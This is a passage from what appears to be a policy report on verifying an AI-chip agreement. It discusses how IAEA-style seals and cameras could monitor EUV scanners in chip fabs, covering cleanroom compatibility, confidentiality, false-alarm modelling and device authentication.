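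The requirements are far stricter inside an EUV scanner. In 2019 ASML's target was fewer than one particle added to the front of the mask for every 10,000 wafers exposed. At the 125 wafers an hour that ASML specified for the NXE:3400B, that is less than one particle in 80 hours of continuous operation. Fomenkov reported that ASML had brought the rate down to about one per 10,000 with a curtain of hydrogen gas, cleaner parts, cleaning inside the machine and less static charge. Zatezalo explains that the scanner prints whatever is on the mask again and again, so one particle can ruin hundreds of chips before anyone notices.

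This target does not apply to a seal on an outer panel. The optics sit in a vacuum behind the covers, where cleanliness and the choice of materials are very important, as Singer reports in *EUV*. A particle from the seal could reach the mask only if it got in while a cover was open. Engineers could remove the seal and wipe the panel before opening the cover, then fit a new seal after closing it.

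Some of the devices considered earlier would have to go deeper inside the machine. A seal between the projection optics and the frame, or a tag on a collector, might sit in the vacuum, and ASML would have to approve the material. An engraved mark would add no material, as long as the maker engraved it before the final cleaning.

Packaging raises a smaller problem. Bits&Chips (2023) describes cleanroom-compatible packaging as at least two layers inside the transport packaging. If an inspector sealed the transport box of a spare module, staff would have to break the seal before the module entered the cleanroom. The seal would therefore have to go on an inner layer and be clean itself.

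### Heat, vibration, radio and light

Fabs may also control temperature, humidity, vibration and static electricity. A 10-watt camera would give off about a tenth as much heat as a person standing beside the machine, so heat should rarely be a problem. Digital cameras have few moving parts, so one without a fan would cause hardly any vibration. The camera would be safer on a wall or column than on the scanner's frame. A camera directly under the ceiling filters would disturb the air, which is meant to flow smoothly downwards.

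Radio signals from wireless seals might disturb the machines. The IAEA reported in 2011 that wireless links inside nuclear facilities had not interfered with operations, but this is weak evidence for a fab, because no nuclear plant depends on sensors as precise as a scanner's. According to Fomenkov, layers printed on different NXE:3400B scanners had to line up to within two nanometres. A host could reasonably insist on optical cable instead, or on a test with the radio switched on while the scanner prints wafers.

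Fabs light their lithography areas yellow because blue and ultraviolet light can expose the photoresist on wafers. The IAEA's backup lamp for cameras uses high-intensity LEDs and would need a yellow filter if its light is white. Any handheld reader that lights up a seal to photograph it would need one too. Stray light would matter little while the wafers were in pods or machines, but more if someone had to open a pod or clear a jam.

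### Service access and safety rules

A camera bracket must not stand where engineers swing out a heavy module. Space is also tight on the floor below, which holds the vacuum pumps and gas-treatment equipment.

A seal on an emergency exit need not block it. The seal could be a thin loop that breaks when someone pushes the door open, and the host would explain the alarm afterwards. Emergency stop buttons and the interlocks that shut off the laser should have no seals.

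SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, publishes a safety guideline for manufacturing equipment called S2, which covers hazards such as electricity, fire, lasers and chemicals. Chipmakers commonly expect new machines to meet it. If an inspectorate attached powered devices to a scanner already in use, the host could ask for a new safety assessment, and ASML might refuse responsibility for faults. A battery-powered seal that only touched the outside would raise fewer of these concerns, but the lithium cells in the IAEA's electronic seal might need approval for use near hydrogen pipes.

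### Are any of the IAEA's devices ready for a cleanroom?

The IAEA builds its devices for nuclear sites, where they may have to withstand radiation. Its descriptions of the seals and cameras cover materials, batteries and data storage, but give no figures for shed particles or released vapour. The most relevant published details for a fab are the finding on wireless links, the 24-hour limit on the adhesive seal and the use of solid-state storage in newer cameras, but none of these shows that a device meets a particular ISO cleanroom class.

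Testing the devices would be fairly straightforward. Fraunhofer IPA has more than 60 test methods and several Class 1 reference cleanrooms, according to its *Testing and Certification for Cleanrooms, Dry Cleanrooms, and Vacuum Environments*. A useful test of a seal would count particles while a machine opened and closed it a few hundred times, since an untouched seal should shed very little. Testers could also measure vapour, vibration and radio emissions. Fraunhofer IPA's guide to such testing lists molecular contamination, vibration and electromagnetic fields alongside particles.

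Even a device that passed might be blamed if something went wrong. Johnston and Maerli (2003) write in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* that an operator will ask the IAEA to remove equipment that has caused an incident, and to find and correct the cause. In a fab, the incident might be an unexplained fall in the share of working chips, and a host that disliked the monitoring would have a motive to blame the seals. Measurements of particles and faulty chips from the weeks before installation would help settle such a dispute.

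### What could a camera reveal?

A camera pointed at a scanner for several years could record:

- the order in which pods arrive and where they go next, which would reveal part of the process for making a chip;
- how many machines the fab has, which models they are and how they are arranged;
- how many wafers each scanner handles and how often it breaks down;
- labels, screens or pod markings that identify customers or products;
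- how ASML's engineers take a module apart, align it and test it.

The inspectorate would already know some of this, because the host would have declared its scanners. A competitor would probably learn more from the fab's output and breakdowns, and a country trying to build its own scanners would learn more from the service methods. A chipmaker that agreed to a camera might expose its customers' and ASML's secrets as well as its own.

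How much secret information is at risk depends on what the inspectorate wants to check. A view of the floor fastenings or of an idle scanner's wafer port would reveal little. Inspectors might need to see inside an open scanner only if they want to check that nobody has modified it, and the host and ASML would most want to withhold that view.

### How could the parties limit what the camera sees?

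The parties could limit what the camera records, where the pictures go and when inspectors see them. Each limit would also make some violations easier to hide.

| Limit | What it would protect | What the inspectorate would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow view of one door or fastening | Neighbouring machines, pods and staff | Anything outside the frame, including where a removed module went |
| Masking part of the picture | Screens, labels and status lamps | Movement behind the mask |
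| Low picture rate | Service methods and wafer counts | Actions too short to appear in two pictures |
| Storage only in the camera | All pictures until the next visit | Early warning, and the whole record if someone destroys the camera |
| Delayed release | Current products and customers | The chance to act while a violation is going on |
| Review on site | All pictures except those that inspectors cite | Second opinions and comparison with other fabs |

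A mask would protect the host best if the camera never recorded the hidden area. Software could blank out that area before storing the picture, but the host would have to trust the software. A metal plate in front of part of the lens would be cruder but easier to check. Either way, a host that knew exactly where the mask was could carry a module through the blind spot, so the mask should cover only fixed objects, such as a screen.

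A camera that takes a picture every ten minutes could still reveal how much of the time a scanner runs. Nobody could count wafers from the pictures, because a scanner that processes 160 wafers an hour spends only 22.5 seconds on each. But the camera would take 1,008 pictures a week. If a lamp on the machine showed whether it was running, the share of pictures with the lamp lit would give the running time to within a few percentage points. The host would have to mask the lamp as well to protect that figure.

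If the violation is production, a delay in viewing the pictures could let the host make many wafers undetected. At 160 wafers an hour, a scanner that the host had declared idle could make about 345,000 exposures in 90 days. If each wafer needed 20 EUV layers (an assumed figure), that would be enough for about 17,000 wafers before anyone looked at the pictures. The camera or an electronic seal could report immediately that something had happened, while the pictures stayed locked until the agreed date.

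The camera at a service door could also stay off until the door's seal detected an opening. It would record nothing during ordinary production, but it would miss anyone who got in without disturbing the seal.

Another option is to analyse the pictures inside the fab and release only the result. Baker and colleagues propose something similar for data centres, where devices that both sides had vetted would compare the chips' activity with what the operator had declared. In a fab, the monitoring equipment might report only that a scanner had moved or that a door had opened at an undeclared time. Inspectors would depend on software that might miss things, and they could not go back and check unless the fab also kept the pictures.

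### How would the host approve a device?

Before accepting a camera or an electronic seal, the host would want to certify it, which means assuring itself that the device is safe and does not collect or send more than the parties agreed. Johnston and Maerli observe that an inspected state could insist on understanding and approving any monitoring hardware brought into its facilities, because it has legitimate concerns about safety, security and espionage.

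The host could study a camera's design and software, take a sample apart and look for a microphone, a hidden radio or extra memory. It could also photograph a test chart with the sample to confirm what the lens and mask let through. Iran negotiated a similar examination of the cameras for Karaj. The host would also need some assurance that the installed camera matched the sample. The inspectorate would want the same assurance, in case the host had altered the camera during the examination.

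Encrypting the camera's pictures keeps outsiders from reading them, but the host may object because it can't check what leaves the building. The camera could instead send unencrypted pictures through a computer that the host controls, with a digital signature that would reveal any change. The host could then inspect every picture before it left the fab, and encrypt the link beyond the fab to keep outsiders from reading them.

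The same worries could limit who handles the seals. Johnston and Maerli point out that a host country that fears espionage may not let foreigners touch its nuclear containers, so its own staff have to attach the seals while inspectors watch. They caution that this could leave the seals more exposed to tampering. A fab's owner might likewise let only its own engineers or ASML's touch a scanner.

### Would a fab accept a foreign camera?

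The host has a good case for refusing cameras. A leak cannot be undone, and future software could extract more from old pictures than anyone expected when the parties agreed on the camera's view. Inspectors might come from countries with rival chipmakers, or later work for one. Customers might move their orders to a fab without cameras. If someone used a camera to plan an attack or steal a process, the inspectorate could hardly compensate the host.

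The inspectorate could reply that the alternatives are often more intrusive. Without a camera, it might need resident inspectors, who would see whole rooms and remember what they saw. It could offer to watch only fastenings, ports and exits, and to leave open machines to random visits. The IAEA's general rule against giving individual states detailed information from its equipment could also limit leaks, although the agency may share some data with a state's own authorities. Under a system the IAEA introduced in 2009, the operator or state first submits an encrypted declaration, then receives the facility's data once the declaration passes automatic checks. A fab's owner could likewise receive copies of the camera's pictures after declaring its machine openings, so that it could not fit the declaration to what the camera had recorded.

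Keeping pictures from rival governments would be harder if those governments were parties to the same agreement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead the coalition, and it supports each country's independent efforts to verify compliance. A Chinese fab might accept a camera that sent its pictures only to an international body, but refuse one whose pictures American officials could demand. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the agreement's drawbacks, but still judge it worth having.

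Fabs already let some outsiders, such as ASML's engineers, see their machines. When the pandemic restricted travel in 2020, equipment makers also used headsets with cameras so that specialists elsewhere could guide an engineer through a repair. In those sessions, the owner wanted the repair, the engineer chose where to look, and the session ended when the work was done. ASML also has a commercial reason to protect its customers' secrets. A permanent camera run by a foreign inspectorate would offer the owner none of these reassurances.

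An owner's security camera is easier to accept because the owner chooses the view, keeps the pictures and decides who sees them. That control is a problem for the inspectorate, because a host that ran the only camera could turn it away or delete incriminating footage. Johnston and Maerli point out that in ordinary security the party doing the monitoring owns both the cameras and the walls they hang on, whereas in treaty monitoring the walls belong to the party that might cheat.

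A camera shared by the fab's owner and the inspectorate might satisfy both. The IAEA designed its current cameras so that other inspectorates or states could use them jointly without extra security measures. The owner could approve the view and receive the same pictures as the inspectorate, while the recording equipment stayed in a tamper-indicating housing that neither side could open alone. The owner would still have to accept being unable to switch the camera off without the inspectorate knowing.

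## How many false alarms would there be?

An inspectorate that sealed 300 working scanners might face about 60 to 1,500 false alarms a year. A false alarm is a sign of tampering, or an inconclusive result, when no violation took place. The range is wide because it depends on assumed error rates. Almost every alarm would have an innocent cause, so the system would work only if inspectors could clear most alarms quickly and cheaply.

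### What sets off a false alarm?

Some false alarms would come from faults in the devices, such as a dead battery or a frozen camera. These faults build up over time, whether or not anyone goes near the scanner. Other false alarms would come from people accidentally damaging working devices. A trolley could snag a fibre loop, or a cleaning cloth could scuff a seal until the reader could no longer match its pattern.

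With a procedural mistake, the device works correctly but its record doesn't match what the host declared. An engineer might open a door before sending notice, or put the right seal on the wrong cover. An inspector might also write down the wrong seal number at installation, and months later the mismatch would look like a swapped seal.

Records can also go missing because a memory card fills up or a data link fails. According to Richter, the IAEA's cameras and electronic seals store their data at the sensor, so they keep it if another part of the system fails. If a fab's devices did the same, inspectors could often fill a gap by reading the sensor. A long gap is more serious, even when everyone knows the cause. For example, the IAEA has lost continuity of knowledge at the Iranian facilities attacked in 2025 (IAEA 2026).

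A complete set of pictures can still be ambiguous, for example if an engineer's back hides the part coming out of the machine. Busy rooms make this worse. Richter describes a film scanner from about 1981 that copied every changed scene to a disc for inspectors to review. The scanner worked well where little happened, but in busy areas the disc often filled up and the review stopped.

### Are there any real figures?

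Neither the IAEA nor any national authority appears to have published a count of broken seals, inconclusive camera records or operators' sealing mistakes. The IAEA reports in *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2018* (2019) that its electronic equipment exceeded a target of 99 percent availability. In 30,000 uses, there could be up to 300 system failures at 99 percent availability and up to 30 at the 99.9 percent that the agency reported in 2025. These figures are rough estimates of device faults and exclude damage and human error.

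The nearest substitute is older data on how often the IAEA met its inspection goals, compiled in FDD's *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017). In 2000, a total of 276 facilities held material that someone could use in a nuclear explosive without first enriching or transmuting it. The IAEA fully met its goal for the scope of inspections at 88 percent of them and partly met it at 7 percent, leaving about 5 percent where it missed the goal. FDD points out that a missed goal is not in itself evidence of diversion.

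These shortfalls had many causes besides seals and cameras, so nobody can convert them into an error rate per seal. Still, inspections fell short at about one in eight of these facilities in a single year, in a system that had been running for decades. The type of plant also seems to matter. In one large group of states in 2010, the IAEA met its objectives at 151 of the 163 power reactors it evaluated, but at only 23 of the 31 plants that convert uranium or make fuel. Staff at those plants presumably handle the material more often than reactor staff do, much as engineers in a fab handle scanner modules. By 2015 the IAEA's annual report no longer gave such results, according to FDD.

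### A simple model

The expected number of false alarms from seals is:

false alarms per year = machines × seals per machine × (openings per seal per year × error rate per opening + spontaneous failures per seal per year)

The error rate covers any damage, mistake or missing record connected with an opening. Spontaneous failures are faults that occur while the seal is closed and nobody is touching it.

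Suppose there are 300 machines with five seals each, and engineers open each seal 20 times a year. That makes 30,000 seal openings a year. If 1 percent of them go wrong, there will be 300 false alarms, and if 0.1 percent do, there will be 30. If one seal in 50 also fails by itself each year, the 1,500 seals will add another 30.

All these inputs are assumptions, and 20 openings per seal is probably too many. To reach that number, engineers would have to open an average of more than three of the five seals at each visit, given the earlier middle estimate of 30 maintenance visits a year for an EUV scanner. If they opened one or two, the average would be about nine openings per seal, and the total would fall to about 165 alarms at a 1 percent error rate.

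The table starts from 330 alarms a year (300 from openings and 30 from spontaneous failures) and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Alarms | Higher value | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 300 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Seals per machine | 5 | 2 | 132 | 10 | 660 |
| Openings per seal per year | 20 | 5 | 105 | 40 | 630 |
| Error rate per opening | 1% | 0.1% | 60 | 5% | 1,530 |
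| Spontaneous failures per seal per year | 0.02 | 0 | 300 | 0.1 | 450 |

The error rate affects the estimate more than any other input, and researchers know the least about it. A trial in a working fab could measure it fairly cheaply, since engineers would only need to open and refit seals during normal maintenance. If training brought the rate down to 0.1 percent, half the remaining alarms would come from seals failing spontaneously, and the inspectorate would gain more from better seals than from more training.

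Checking each seal as soon as someone fits it can reduce mistakes. In 2018 the IAEA developed or improved a procedure for a spent-fuel store in Lithuania in which operators seal the casks themselves, using a secured electronic reader, in view of the agency's cameras. An engineer in a fab could use a similar reader to find a badly fitted seal before leaving the machine.

Sealing fewer parts would reduce false alarms even more. If inspectors put only two seals on each scanner, both on the projection optics, and engineers opened each seal once every two years, the same error and failure rates would produce 15 alarms a year from 300 machines. With five seals on each scanner, there would be 30 alarms a year even if all 300 scanners were idle and nobody opened a seal.

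Cameras would add more alarms. If each of 300 scanners had one camera that recorded 30 visits a year, inspectors would have 9,000 sets of pictures a year. If they could not interpret 2 percent of those, they would have another 180 cases to resolve. The alarms would also arrive unevenly, because one bad batch of seals could cause dozens in a few weeks.

### How much work would this make?

The 30,000 seal openings in the example exceed the number of seals the IAEA checks worldwide in a year, which was 23,600 in 2020 and 26,000 in 2023. Software could match most electronic seal logs to the host's declarations without an inspector, so the job would be easier than this comparison suggests. But the system would still be large by the IAEA's standards, with 1,500 seals to read at the fabs. At the end of 2018, the agency remotely collected 560 data streams from electronic seals.

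Alarms would take up more of the inspectors' time. The IAEA's verifications in 2023 took an average of four and a half days in the field. If every alarm took that long, 330 alarms would take about 1,500 days, or a tenth of the agency's total for that year. Alarms would take about 7,000 days, nearly half the total, at a 5 percent error rate, and about 270 days at 0.1 percent.

The IAEA's count of days includes travel and rest, so inspectors living near the fabs would need far fewer days. If the 300 scanners were spread across 15 fabs, each fab would have about 22 alarms a year, or one every 17 days. A small resident team could manage that alongside its other work. The inspectorate would also need technicians. In 2018 the IAEA spent about 1,000 days in the field installing, maintaining and supporting its equipment, not counting travel.

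The host's costs depend on whether an alarm stops production. If each of the 330 alarms kept a scanner idle for four hours, the host would lose about €95 million a year at the 2014 rate of €72,000 an hour. The parties would therefore want a rule that let the scanner keep running while inspectors investigated most kinds of alarm.

### What does one alarm mean?

Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability, shows how far an alarm should raise inspectors' suspicion. It needs three numbers for a single seal opening:

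- *p* is the probability, before any alarm, that the opening involves a violation.
- *d* is the detection rate, the probability of an alarm if there is a violation.
- *f* is the false alarm rate, the probability of an alarm if there is none.

The probability of a violation after an alarm is then:

pd ÷ (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose that three of the 30,000 openings involve a violation, so *p* is 1 in 10,000. The devices detect 90 percent of violations and give a false alarm at 1 percent of innocent openings. On average, there would be 2.7 genuine alarms and 300 false ones. The probability that any one alarm is genuine is 2.7 ÷ 302.7, or about 0.9 percent. Inspectors would investigate about 111 false alarms for each violation they found.

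Better detection would hardly raise the probability that an alarm is genuine. Even if the devices caught every violation, only 1 percent of alarms would be genuine. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise the probability to about 8 percent. At the original rates, an alarm would be as likely to be genuine as false if about 330 of the 30,000 openings involved violations.

The result also depends on *p*, which nobody can measure. A government that trusted the host might put *p* at 1 in 100,000 and conclude that an alarm had less than a 0.1 percent chance of being genuine, while a rival that suspected the host might put it at 1 in 1,000 and get 8 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly. An agreement should therefore specify what inspectors do after each kind of alarm, so that the parties don't have to agree on *p*.

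### How would inspectors resolve an alarm?

The IAEA raises anomalies and inconsistencies with the state concerned and takes further action if needed (IAEA, 2020). It must address every anomaly it has identified before it can conclude that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful use. If a fab inspectorate adopted the same standard and resolved 95 percent of 330 alarms within the year, it still could not issue a clean report until it had addressed the other 16 or so.

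Inspectors would probably check the records first, because that takes the least effort. Suppose a seal's log shows that someone opened a door at 2:10 a.m. without notice. If ASML's service report and the scanner's own data both show that the droplet generator failed at 1:40, an engineer probably forgot to send the notice. These two records would be more persuasive than a note the host wrote afterwards.

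If the records did not settle the matter, inspectors could look at a second device. The IAEA developed or improved procedures for pairing devices in this way at dry stores for spent fuel in Romania and Spain in 2018, and approved another for a store in Brazil in the year to June 2025. In the example above, suppose a camera flags 80 percent of violations and 2 percent of innocent openings, and that its errors are independent of the seal's. The inspectorate could combine the two in different ways:

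- If it pursued only the openings that both devices flagged, it would have about six false alarms a year instead of 300, and about one alarm in four would be genuine. But it would detect only 72 percent of violations.
- If it pursued every opening that either device flagged, it would detect 98 percent of violations but have almost 900 false alarms.

The IAEA acts on a fault in either device, which is reasonable for a cask that nobody opens. In a fab, it would probably be better to check the records whenever either device flags an opening, but visit the machine only if both do.

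The benefit also depends on the devices failing for different reasons. An engineer who opens the wrong door would set off both the seal and the camera, and a power cut might affect both. If the camera flagged 30 percent of the openings where the seal had given a false alarm, 90 false alarms would remain instead of six.

An inspector visiting the scanner could examine the seal, look for marks around the door and read the tags on the modules behind it. Speed would matter because engineers would soon need to open the machine again. In 2018 the IAEA took a median of 118 days from collecting a uranium sample to finishing its evaluation. If a suspect seal took that long to analyse, then on the middle estimate engineers would open an EUV scanner about ten more times before the result arrived.

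The parties could set deadlines to prevent such delays. Under the IAEA criteria that FDD describes, inspections at a facility fully met their timeliness goal only if the agency resolved anomalies within a set period. They missed the goal if the agency overran that period by more than 30 percent.

### What would it mean to re-measure a scanner?

When seals and cameras fail at a nuclear site, inspectors can check the material itself. They count the items, weigh them and measure their radiation, usually to within a few percent. Laboratory analysis of samples is typically accurate to within 1 percent, according to the IAEA.

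No single measurement would do the same for a scanner. What inspectors could recheck would depend on which claim the alarm put in doubt.

| Claim | What inspectors could check again | What they still might not know |
|---|---|---|
| The scanner is present | Tags on the frame and main modules | Where the scanner was during the gap |
| It has not run | Laser pulse count, tin used, wear on the collector | Whether it ran briefly, or whether someone reset a counter or replaced a part |
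| Nobody has modified it | Parts, software version, performance in a test run | Whether the host held back its performance during the test |
| Nobody has diverted modules | Count of tagged modules in the machine and the stores | Whether a module left and came back |

An inspector could confirm in minutes that a scanner was present, so a false alarm from a seal on the floor fastenings would do little lasting harm.

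Evidence that a scanner has run is harder to recover. One possible test is to measure wear on the collector, which Chen says loses 10 percent of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses. If wear is steady, 90 days of secret production at 50,000 pulses a second would reduce reflectivity by almost 20 percent, which inspectors could probably detect if they had measured it beforehand. A week would reduce it by only about 1.5 percent, which might be too little to notice. Newer collectors may also wear more slowly, and a host with a spare could replace the worn one.

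Inspectors could test for modifications by having the scanner process a batch of wafers and comparing its speed and precision with the first check. A collector that raised output from 160 to 185 wafers an hour would be obvious if the machine ran at full speed. But the host could slow the machine down with a software setting, so the test would show only the minimum the scanner could do. Legitimate repairs also change performance slightly. If inspectors allowed a 5 percent difference to avoid false alarms, the host could improve performance by up to 5 percent without triggering an alarm.

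For a more thorough check, inspectors would open the modules and compare each part with ASML's drawings. That could take the scanner out of production for days, contaminate or misalign the optics, and expose the secrets that the host and ASML most want to protect. Inspectors would probably do this only if they had very serious suspicions, so during their first check they should record measurements they can easily repeat, such as the collector's reflectivity, the laser's pulse count and the results of a short test run.

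### Could a host hide a violation among honest mistakes?

A host that expected 22 false alarms a year at one fab could disguise a few violations as false alarms. It might fit an unauthorised part during a genuine repair, leave the door open too long and blame an inexperienced engineer. It could also stage harmless mistakes for several months, until inspectors came to see that kind of alarm as normal. Inspectors cannot test some excuses. Iraq's claim that an exploding engine had damaged a camera was plausible, but a government with something to hide could have made the same claim.

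The agreement could allow each fab a set number of alarms a year, say 34, before closer inspection begins. If alarms are independent of each other, an honest fab that averages 22 will exceed this limit in about 0.6 percent of years. With 15 such fabs, one of them would exceed it about once every 11 years, which seems tolerable. But a host that added five disguised violations in a year would exceed the limit only about 6 percent of the time. A limit like this would catch careless fabs and large-scale cheating, but would rarely catch a handful of violations.

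Random checks would work better against a small number of disguised violations. Suppose inspectors reviewed the records for every alarm and closely examined the scanner after a randomly chosen quarter of them. If close examinations found 80 percent of violations, inspectors would have a 20 percent chance of discovering each disguised violation and a 67 percent chance of finding at least one of five. Across 300 scanners, this would require about 80 close examinations a year.

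The host must not know which alarms inspectors will check until the engineers have finished the work and closed the machine. Inspectors should also check some openings that raised no alarm, or the host could concentrate on defeating the seals and cameras. The IAEA already relies on surprise at some sites. In 2018 it prepared a procedure for unannounced inspections at a Swiss laboratory, and it considers better randomisation key to effective and efficient safeguards.

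Penalties for repeated errors could backfire. If a fab lost production time whenever an engineer made a mistake, engineers would have a reason to hide small ones, and inspectors would then find unexplained discrepancies instead of reported errors. It would be better to treat a mistake leniently if the host reported it within a few hours, and to count it against the limit only if inspectors found it first. A fab that exceeded the limit might have to retrain its staff, and then accept an inspector at every opening.

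### The trade between false alarms and missed violations

Inspectors can reduce false alarms by ignoring small irregularities, but they will then miss more violations. For example, they could check how long a door stays open during a collector swap. Suppose honest swaps take six hours on average and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one hour, and that fitting an unauthorised part adds two hours. The table shows what would happen over 300 honest swaps. All the numbers are for illustration.

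| Inspectors query any swap longer than | Honest swaps queried | Chance of catching an unauthorised part |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 48 | 84% |
| 8 hours | 7 | 50% |
| 9 hours | Fewer than 1 | 16% |

With this evidence alone, inspectors can reduce false alarms only by accepting a higher chance of missing an unauthorised part. Better information would reduce both kinds of error. If engineers declared any extra work in advance, inspectors could predict how long each swap should take. Suppose the typical error in that prediction was half an hour. If inspectors queried every swap that ran more than an hour over the prediction, they would query seven legitimate swaps and have a 98 percent chance of catching the unauthorised part.

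A host might respond by slowing every swap so that eight hours looked normal. Inspectors could guard against this by comparing the fab's times with ASML's records of the same job elsewhere. They could also use different limits for different claims. If a seal or camera suggested that a whole scanner had left its bay, inspectors should respond every time, because checking would take minutes and they could lose track of the machine if they missed a violation.

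## How can inspectors trust a device left in the host's building?

Inspectors can be fairly confident that a picture came from their own camera and that nobody altered it afterwards, but they can be much less sure what was in front of the lens. No published test shows that these devices would hold out against a state with an advanced chip industry, which is the kind of state inspectors would have to monitor under an agreement on AI chips.

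### Why is this harder than ordinary security?

In treaty monitoring, the potential violator is a state that controls the building and whose staff work beside the monitoring equipment every day, often unsupervised. A bank's camera guards mainly against thieves with limited money and skill, but a state can hire experts in electronics, encryption and covert entry. Johnston and Maerli estimate that a state can also command at least a million times the people and money of an individual or small group.

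An engineer who tampered with a seal on government orders would be acting loyally and would probably go unpunished, whereas an employee who helps to rob a bank betrays the employer and risks prison. The host would also have more time than a thief, because a bank alarm brings guards within minutes, but inspectors may not find evidence of tampering for months.

In 2003 Johnston and Maerli criticised the IAEA for borrowing equipment designed for an easier job, such as the metal cap seal, which had changed very little from its US original. They also questioned leaving instruments unattended at inspected sites under seals they considered too weak. They called protecting cameras in a building that the adversary owns "a largely unsolved problem". The IAEA has since introduced cameras with much stronger protection, but these are still installed in buildings the host owns.

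In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices*, Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002) found weaknesses in every seal they tested and reported that simple changes to a seal or its use could often make it much more effective.

### What do inspectors have to trust?

Authentication is the inspectorate's assurance that a device is genuine and unaltered and that its data are true. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* divides this into three conditions: the system matches its design, works as designed, and has no hidden features that would let a violation pass. In a fab, the inspectorate would need assurance about:

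- the device, which has to be the unit that the inspectorate approved, with nothing added or replaced;
- its software and keys (a key is a secret number that the device uses to sign or encrypt data, so anyone who obtained it could produce false records that looked genuine);
- its view, which has to show the real machine;
- its data, which have to be complete, unaltered and correctly dated;
- its supply chain, including whoever made the chips inside it.

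So few companies make advanced chips that a camera's processor might come from the company the camera is monitoring. Hadfi (2014), in *Next Generation Surveillance System (NGSS)*, reports that independent third parties assessed the reliability of suppliers when the IAEA bought its current cameras. Assessing a supplier would not establish what was inside each chip. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by using older, simpler chips, which many more companies can make.

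### Unique features and tamper-indicating enclosures

The first defence is a physical feature that is hard to reproduce, such as the scratches inside a metal cap seal. Electronic devices can have similar features. Scher and Thiergart suggest identifying AI chips by a private key or by a "physical unclonable function", which derives an identifier from tiny manufacturing differences between chips. They warn that a determined adversary could defeat basic serial numbers.

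A camera's image sensor also has a unique pattern of small errors that shows up faintly in its pictures. The IAEA tested whether software could identify cameras from this pattern, and the preliminary results were promising (Simlinger, Rocchi and Hadfi, 2014, *Use of Specialized Security Techniques to Enhance the Authenticity of Surveillance Data*). Inspectors could use such a check to detect a substituted camera without visiting the fab, although a match would not show that the rest of the camera was unaltered.

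The second defence is a tamper-indicating enclosure, a housing built so that entering it leaves a visible or electronic trace. Smartt and Gastelum (2015), in *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, a Current Survey*, describe enclosures on three scales: the body of a seal or camera, a cabinet or container, and a whole room. The enclosures work in several ways:

- Some materials show damage. Anodised aluminium has a surface layer that looks different from the metal underneath, and brittle ceramic or glass breaks into pieces that are hard to reassemble.
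- Optical fibres or conductive fabric in the walls can register a break electronically.
- A sensor inside can detect a change in light or pressure when someone opens the box.
- Inspectors can scan an ordinary metal container with an eddy-current instrument, which detects cutting, drilling or welding through changes in the metal's electrical and magnetic properties.

The IAEA's electronic seal combines several of these methods. Small switches monitor the housing, and a foil of fine wires lines the inside to detect drilling. If someone opens the electronics, the seal erases its keys and becomes unusable. An emergency battery that lasts about ten years keeps this function working if the main batteries run out (IAEA). The host could therefore destroy the seal, but should not be able to open it and put it back undetected.

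These methods would suit a camera in a fab better than a whole scanner. Smartt and Gastelum warn that normal work in industrial settings can scratch or break enclosures, that large surfaces are harder to inspect by eye, and that inspectors may not be able to reach the back or underside of a fixed object. A scanner has all three problems, but an inspectorate could more easily protect a camera high on a wall or a cabinet that holds its recording equipment.

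### How does the IAEA protect a picture?

The IAEA's current camera has three layers of cryptographic protection, according to Fournier. Fournier does not list the layers. The IAEA's documents describe digital signatures, encryption and a protected network connection, which may or may not be the same three. A picture goes through roughly these steps:

1. Light passes through the lens to the image sensor. The sensor, the critical electronics and the keys are all inside a sealed core with its own tamper detection. Technicians can replace parts outside the core without affecting the authenticity of the pictures.
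2. The camera calculates a digital signature from the picture and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but cannot use the public key to create a new one. If someone changes even one dot of the picture, the check fails.
3. The signed data include a time or a counter. Without one, someone could send last Tuesday's picture again today, and its signature would still be valid.
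4. The camera can then encrypt the picture, which is a separate step from signing it.
5. If the host allows remote monitoring, the picture travels to Vienna through a virtual private network, an encrypted connection across the public internet.
6. The IAEA's software checks the signature before an inspector reviews the picture.

Inspectors need a trustworthy clock for the third step. If the host could reset the camera's clock, it might be able to make a picture from one day look as if it came from another. The IAEA therefore requires authentication for commands that set the time or change how often the camera takes pictures.

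The camera's nightly status reports, known as state-of-health messages, cover its battery, temperature, storage and any signs of tampering. Technicians normally review them daily, though a review may come up to three working days late. The messages need signatures because a host could otherwise disable the camera and forge messages reporting that it was working normally. Some also need encryption. A message about a failed backup battery, for example, would reveal when the camera was easiest to attack, though it is sensitive only until someone replaces the battery.

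A host could also exploit detailed readings from a measuring instrument. The IAEA warns that an operator who knew an instrument's exact errors could adjust its declarations to hide small diversions. Suppose inspectors estimated a scanner's production from its power use, to within 2 percent. If the scanner exposed 160 wafers an hour and ran 90 percent of the time, a host that knew the error could hide about three exposures an hour, or roughly 25,000 a year. A host that insisted on seeing every reading before the data left the building would know the error.

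The last defence is laboratory examination. An independent body looks for weaknesses in every type of seal that the IAEA authorises and in every type of unattended monitor. Sandia National Laboratories assessed the electronic seal in the late 1990s, according to Haddal and colleagues. Such an assessment covers the design but cannot show what has happened to a particular seal after three years in a host's building, so inspectors also have to bring some devices back and take them apart.

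A device's protections can also become outdated. In *Beyond the Next Generation Surveillance System*, Finker, Moeslinger and Rocchi (2016) dated the technology in the current cameras to about 2007 and expected the IAEA to need new ones from 2025. They wanted the next system to last at least ten years after installation. In that time, a chipmaker's laboratory might replace its instruments several times, and advances in mathematics could weaken a camera's encryption or signatures. The parties would need a way to update the software without letting either side make hidden changes.

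### Why can a signed picture still be false?

A valid signature shows which camera produced a picture and that nobody has changed the picture since, but the scene may have been staged. Baldwin, Sickafoose and colleagues point out in *Authentication Approaches for Standoff Video Surveillance* that signing starts at the camera, so it cannot expose tampering "before the lens". If someone put a photograph of an idle scanner in front of the camera, the camera would sign a genuine picture of the photograph. The trick with two identical casks would also produce valid signatures.

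Baldwin and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, placing each camera in another camera's field of view, so that anyone approaching it would appear in the other's pictures. This would be fairly easy in a fab, but the extra cameras would also capture more of the bay, which the host may not accept.

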